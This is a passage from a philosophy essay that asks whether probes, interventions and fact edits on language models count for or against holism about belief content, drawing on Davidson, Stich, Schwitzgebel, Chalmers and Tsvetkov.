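An atomist can reply that the lever has the content "the gun is loaded" and lacks only the attitude of belief. But the lever may not have this content. In many designs an empty cartridge case also raises it, so it might mean "there is a cartridge or an empty case in the chamber". The lever has too few connections to settle which it means. The manufacturer's purpose might settle it, since Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions can give an artificial system's states their functions. In that case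 the lever gets its content from people who have many other beliefs.

If holists ruled that a state cannot be a belief simply because the system has no other beliefs, no experiment could count against holism. A fair test therefore needs a state that guides a wide range of decisions. But no state can do this alone. A system that represents that a gun is loaded has no reason to lock it away unless it also has some information about children, accidents or locks. The claim that a belief needs some other beliefs thus nearly follows from what we expect a belief to do, and it would be surprising if a probe cast doubt on it.

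Extreme holism is easier to challenge. Suppose researchers changed a model's answer about the capital of Australia, then found that its state about McKinley still had the same causes, the same effects in every test and the same distances from neighbouring states. Extreme holism implies that the content of the McKinley state would still have changed. A holist could maintain this without contradiction, but the supposed change would explain nothing that the model does.

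### The argument that probes presuppose holism

The holist's own argument starts from how researchers justify their interpretation of a probe:

1. A probe reads the content p only if the state means p, and not something else that accompanies p in the data.
2. To establish what the state means, researchers have to examine how it relates to many other states.
3. If researchers can establish what a state means only by examining its relations to other states, it has its meaning because of those relations.
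4. So a successful probe presupposes holism.

Premise 2 is mostly a fair description of the research. Negations, paraphrases and coherence tests all compare the model's states with one another. The labels in the training data, however, connect the state with the web of beliefs of the researcher, who knows where Tripoli is and which sentences state its location, and they don't show that the model has any related attitudes.

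Interventions reveal relations inside the model. A direction has two ends, and the labels determine which end the researcher calls "true". That end represents "true" in the model only if later layers use it that way. Goldstein and Levinstein give an example with grammatical number. After "I ate these", a model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". If a researcher changes the state for "these" from plural to singular and the preference reverses, there is good reason to think the state represents number. If the preference for "apples" grew instead, the researcher would have to reconsider that interpretation, even if the probe was highly accurate.

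Millière and Buckner extend the method to mistakes. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe classifies the state for the subject as plural. If a researcher pushes that state toward singular and the verb becomes singular too, this is evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject, rather than represented it correctly and gone wrong later. But they point out that the experiment can reveal an error only if a theory of content already supplies the standard of correctness.

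Davidson compared ascribing beliefs to people with assigning numbers to things we measure. Suppose stone A balances stone B, and the two together balance stone C. We can assign the stones the numbers 1, 1 and 2, or equally well 5, 5 and 10. The number 5 for stone A is uninformative by itself, because it records how A compares with the other stones, and there is no number inside the stone. Davidson thought that we use sentences to keep track of beliefs in much the same way. When we say that someone believes that the gun is loaded, we relate their state to a sentence of ours, which is useful because the logical relations among our sentences match relations among their states. A probe's output of 0.9 for a sentence is similarly hard to interpret until we know the probe's outputs for the sentence's negation and for related sentences.

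The comparison supports premise 2 but not premise 3. Stone A would have the same mass if B and C had never existed, and only the number assigned to it depends on the pattern. An atomist can likewise say that we need a web of beliefs to find out what a state means, but that the web doesn't give the state its meaning. Davidson used the comparison partly to show that we can ascribe beliefs without supposing that there are objects before the mind.

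Holists can answer that physicists can say what mass is without mentioning a balance, by saying that a massive object resists acceleration and attracts other objects. Atomists need a comparable account of content, and the problems about entailment and the frog show that it is hard to give. Until they have one, representationalists should treat premise 3 as an open question. Interpretivists like Davidson will accept the premise anyway.

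The researchers needn't take sides on holism about content. Herrmann and Levinstein come closest to doing so in a footnote, where they say that their coherence standard plays a role similar to Davidson's demand for coherence. But a researcher could use that standard and remain an atomist, just as a technician can check a thermometer against others without supposing that their readings determine the water's temperature. The research presupposes only methodological holism, which is about evidence.

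A related argument starts from ordinary conversation instead of probes. Millière and Buckner report that Cappelen and Dever argue that people are justified in saying that language models answer questions. Answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, and these require others, so people are also justified in attributing a whole network of mental states to the models. Because the argument assumes holism, someone who doubts that a model has this network can instead conclude that it doesn't answer questions in the sense that people do.

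### States below the level of belief

According to the third reading, probes and interventions have shown only that a network has information that affects its output, and having a belief takes more than that. If so, a probe could find a perfectly isolated state without finding an isolated belief.

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) discusses human states of this kind. English speakers follow grammatical rules they have never heard of. If linguists are right, a state in the speaker's brain carries each rule and helps cause beliefs about which sentences are grammatical. Suppose R is one of these rules, and a linguist believes that if R is a rule of English, Noam Chomsky is mistaken. The brain state that carries R won't lead the linguist to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. The linguist may even deny in print that R is a rule of English.

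Stich calls such states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief, and argues that beliefs differ from them in two ways. We have conscious access to our beliefs, and our beliefs are inferentially integrated, which means they readily combine to produce new ones.

Conscious access and integration could occur separately. A post on the Brains Blog, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who is disposed to judge that a certain grammatical principle holds, and who believes that if it does, Chomsky is mistaken, but who isn't disposed to draw the conclusion. We would naturally say that this person believes the principle and is being irrational, which suggests that conscious access matters more than integration. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a language model, so experiments can investigate only integration.

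The states that researchers have found differ a good deal in how integrated they are. As far as anyone has shown, the Othello network's state for c4 affects only its predictions of moves, so it resembles the linguist's state for R. When researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the change affected the travel directions it gave but not everything it wrote about Paris. False facts implanted through documents had wider effects. Integration seems to be a matter of degree, and networks may have no sharp line between subdoxastic states and beliefs.

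*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes this evidence cautiously. It argues that some of the models' behaviour depends on subpersonal representations, of the sort that psychologists use to explain much human and animal behaviour, but leaves open how these representations get their content and whether any of them are beliefs. By contrast, *Understanding Large Language Models* infers from an accurate truth probe that the model is already determining, in its early and middle layers, whether a statement is true, so a wrong answer needn't mean that it was unable to tell. The probe shows that the information was available before the answer. This doesn't settle whether the model had determined anything, because the linguist's brain also contains information about R, and the linguist gets R wrong.

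In *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Tsvetkov doubts that the probes have found propositions at all. A network could represent a square and a colour separately, and a probe that receives both could combine them. She argues that the method that decodes where people live has the same weakness. If the text says that Bob lives in Peru, the vectors for "Bob" and "Peru" carry matching markers. But this is like giving two files the same folder label, which doesn't merge their contents. Tsvetkov wants evidence that the network itself combines the parts into one structure, such as a longer vector with a segment for each part.

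Her warning about probes is sound, but this requirement seems too strict. The words of a written sentence also remain separate, and their order is enough to relate them. The test should be whether the system uses the relation. When Feng and colleagues erased the differences between the markers, the model could no longer match each country to the right person, so it had been using those differences.

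Tsvetkov is more convincing when she points out that no vector in this method represents the relation itself, which the researchers supplied. A representationalist who claims that the model believes Bob lives in Peru needs evidence that the model distinguishes living in Peru from visiting or governing it.

Eric Schwitzgebel's theory of belief also supports the third reading. On his theory, to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions we associate with believing it, such as saying so when asked, acting accordingly, drawing obvious conclusions and feeling surprised if it turns out to be false. He considers a student who learns that the philosopher Mengzi debated Gaozi and forgets it over several decades. If the belief were a stored item, the student would have to lose it at a particular moment. Schwitzgebel thinks it is more accurate to say that the student gradually loses the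 dispositions.

On this view, a probe finds at most part of what causes some of the dispositions. The theory leads naturally to a weak form of holism, since drawing conclusions from a belief usually requires other beliefs. It is difficult to apply to AI because some of the dispositions, such as feeling surprised, involve conscious experience. Chalmers mentions that Schwitzgebel has proposed a substitute, "belief*", that avoids questions about consciousness.

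The third reading is compatible with language models having beliefs. In a comment on the newsletter pauldfr, a co-author of the philosopher Harvey Lederman defends what they call "objective interpretationism". They hold that what others would call merely "as if" mental states really are mental states. Someone with this view could agree that a probe has found only a subdoxastic state and still ascribe the belief to the model on other grounds.

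The third reading does not completely protect holism either, because subdoxastic states also have contents. Suppose the linguist reads a convincing paper and comes to believe that R is a rule of English. The linguist now seems to believe what a state in their own brain has represented since childhood. But that earlier state had its content without being connected to the linguist's beliefs. An atomist can therefore ask why the new state should need a web of beliefs to have this content, even if it needs one to be a belief.

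A holist could deny that the two states have the same content and say that linguists describe the earlier one in the words of the later one for convenience. A better reply may be that the earlier state belonged to a different web, that of the other rules in the linguist's language system. One could say the same of the Othello network, where the legality of a move depends on several squares together. But this reply revises holism by making content depend on relations among representations in general, whereas Davidson spoke only of relations among attitudes.

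### Thermostats and thought logs

Chalmers is less interested in which states deserve the name "belief". He thinks there are several notions of belief and that disputes about which is the real one are partly verbal. He uses a broader category, generalized attitudes, under which a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70. He wants this category for a project he calls thought logging, which would produce a running list of a system's attitudes from its computational states and relevant facts about its environment. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgment with a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and finally the move.

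Deciding what belongs in the log requires knowing what the program's states represent. Chalmers finds two principles in most theories of content. A state's content depends on what causes the state, according to the information principle, and on what the state causes, according to the use principle. Probes rely on information, and interventions add evidence about use. Causal tracing relies almost entirely on use. Chalmers thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy. Use works better for those but often leaves more than one interpretation open.

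If this is right, holism could be true of some contents and false of others. On theories that explain a concept by the inferences it supports, other concepts help to determine its content. There is less reason to expect this of perceptual concepts. The best-known probes for single propositions concern discs, beakers and keys, and the content of these concepts plausibly depends mostly on the information they carry. The success of these probes is therefore little evidence about whether the belief that McKinley was assassinated could have its content without other beliefs.

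The thermostat comes close to having one content without any others. But Dennett pointed out that the control unit of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water level in a tank. Its inner state means "too cold" rather than "too low" only because the unit is connected to a temperature sensor and a heater. If the device had more sensors and more ways to respond, fewer interpretations would fit. Perhaps, then, a content is more definite when the system has more contents, though a very simple system can have a rough content with hardly any others. Davidson could accept this about generalized attitudes while denying that the thermostat believes anything.

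Thought logging also faces the problem that one belief seems to come with infinitely many others. A program that believes moving the queen to f8 will win is presumably also disposed to accept that either this move will win or the moon is made of cheese, and any other statement of the form "p or q" with that belief as p. Chalmers suggests recording only active or significant attitudes. Tsvetkov thinks such filters don't easily solve the problem. She adds that networks represent more features than they have units, so the directions for different features overlap. A single vector might partly match both the belief that Alice admires Bob and the desire to visit Peru.

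A holist can accept a log with one line per attitude, just as they can accept a table of weights with one line per stone, and add only that we can't interpret a line without the others. Chalmers also proposes an extended version, "reason logging", which links each attitude to the ones it supports. Holists and atomists could both use this log. A holist who explains content by inference would say that the links help to determine what the entries mean, while an atomist would say that they record relations among entries whose meanings are already complete.

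### Three kinds of localization and two strengths of holism

The best reading depends on what the researchers have localized. In the table, weak holism is the view that a belief requires some related beliefs. This includes Davidson's view that it requires many.

| What researchers localize | Best reading | Weak holism | Extreme holism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truth direction for many statements | The method presupposes that one must compare many states | No conflict | No conflict, because the direction has no particular proposition as its content |
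| One named proposition, such as "the disc on c4 is mine" | Something else, unless the state is widely integrated | No conflict, because the network has many related states | Conflict, if the content stays the same while other contents change |
| A stored fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is | Something else, namely the vehicle of a possible belief | No conflict | Conflict, if an edit changes one content and leaves others exactly the same |

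The Othello probes are evidence against one form of extreme holism, the view that a state's content depends on everything else the network represents at that moment. In thousands of positions that differ on the other 63 squares, the same direction indicates that the disc on c4 belongs to the player about to move. Pushing activations along such directions also changes the predicted moves as the rules would lead us to expect. If this form of holism were true, the state would have a different content in almost every position, and it would be hard to explain why one description predicts its effects so well.

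An extreme holist can limit the claim to standing attitudes, which are the same in every game because the weights are the same. Edits to stored facts challenge this version because they change the weights. But the conflict in the table is conditional, because an edit that doesn't change the other vehicles leaves their contents unchanged only if content doesn't depend on the whole web. A holist who accepts degrees of similarity can say that the other contents changed very slightly. Testing that claim would require a measure of content that can distinguish a very small change from none.
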